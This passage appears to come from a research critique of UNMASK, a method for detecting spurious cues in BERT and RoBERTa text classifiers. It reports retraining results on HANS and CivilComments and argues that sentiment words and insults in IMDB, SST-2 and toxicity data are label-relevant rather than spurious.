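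The Python expressions can also sort training texts into groups for retraining. Giving less weight to examples that can be classified from the cues alone raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0 percent, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. The 71.8 percent result left out the cue that had failed the one-at-a-time test. Including that cue gave 70.7 percent, which is little different because results varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs.

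### Whether sentiment words were ever label-irrelevant

On two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, UNMASK selected words such as "awful", "superb" and "worst", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them by UNMASK's criterion. In a single training run, the average change was −0.7 points on IMDB and −0.3 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result because such words express the sentiment that the label records, and they take it as a sign that the test works.

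But these words were never label-irrelevant, since replacing "awful" with "superb" often changes the correct label. GPT-4o proposed them despite its instructions, and the statistical filter did not remove them because it measures association. A cue edit is the wrong test for such words. Other signs of disapproval keep the edited review negative, and a classifier that simply counts sentiment words would respond to those signs and could still predict the correct label. The result therefore does not support Ravuru and Srivastava's further claim that the models have learned to ignore these words.

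The toxicity results cast doubt on whether the test can recognise label-relevant words in general. One of the ten cues there is a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "awful" is part of what makes a review negative. Yet removing the insults had the largest effect of all, −67 points for BERT, and UNMASK classed them as a spurious cue. The difference may be that a negative review usually contains several signs of disapproval, while a toxic comment may depend on one word. A label edit is more informative for label-relevant words. If someone replaces "awful" with "superb" and the review becomes positive, BERT's prediction should change.
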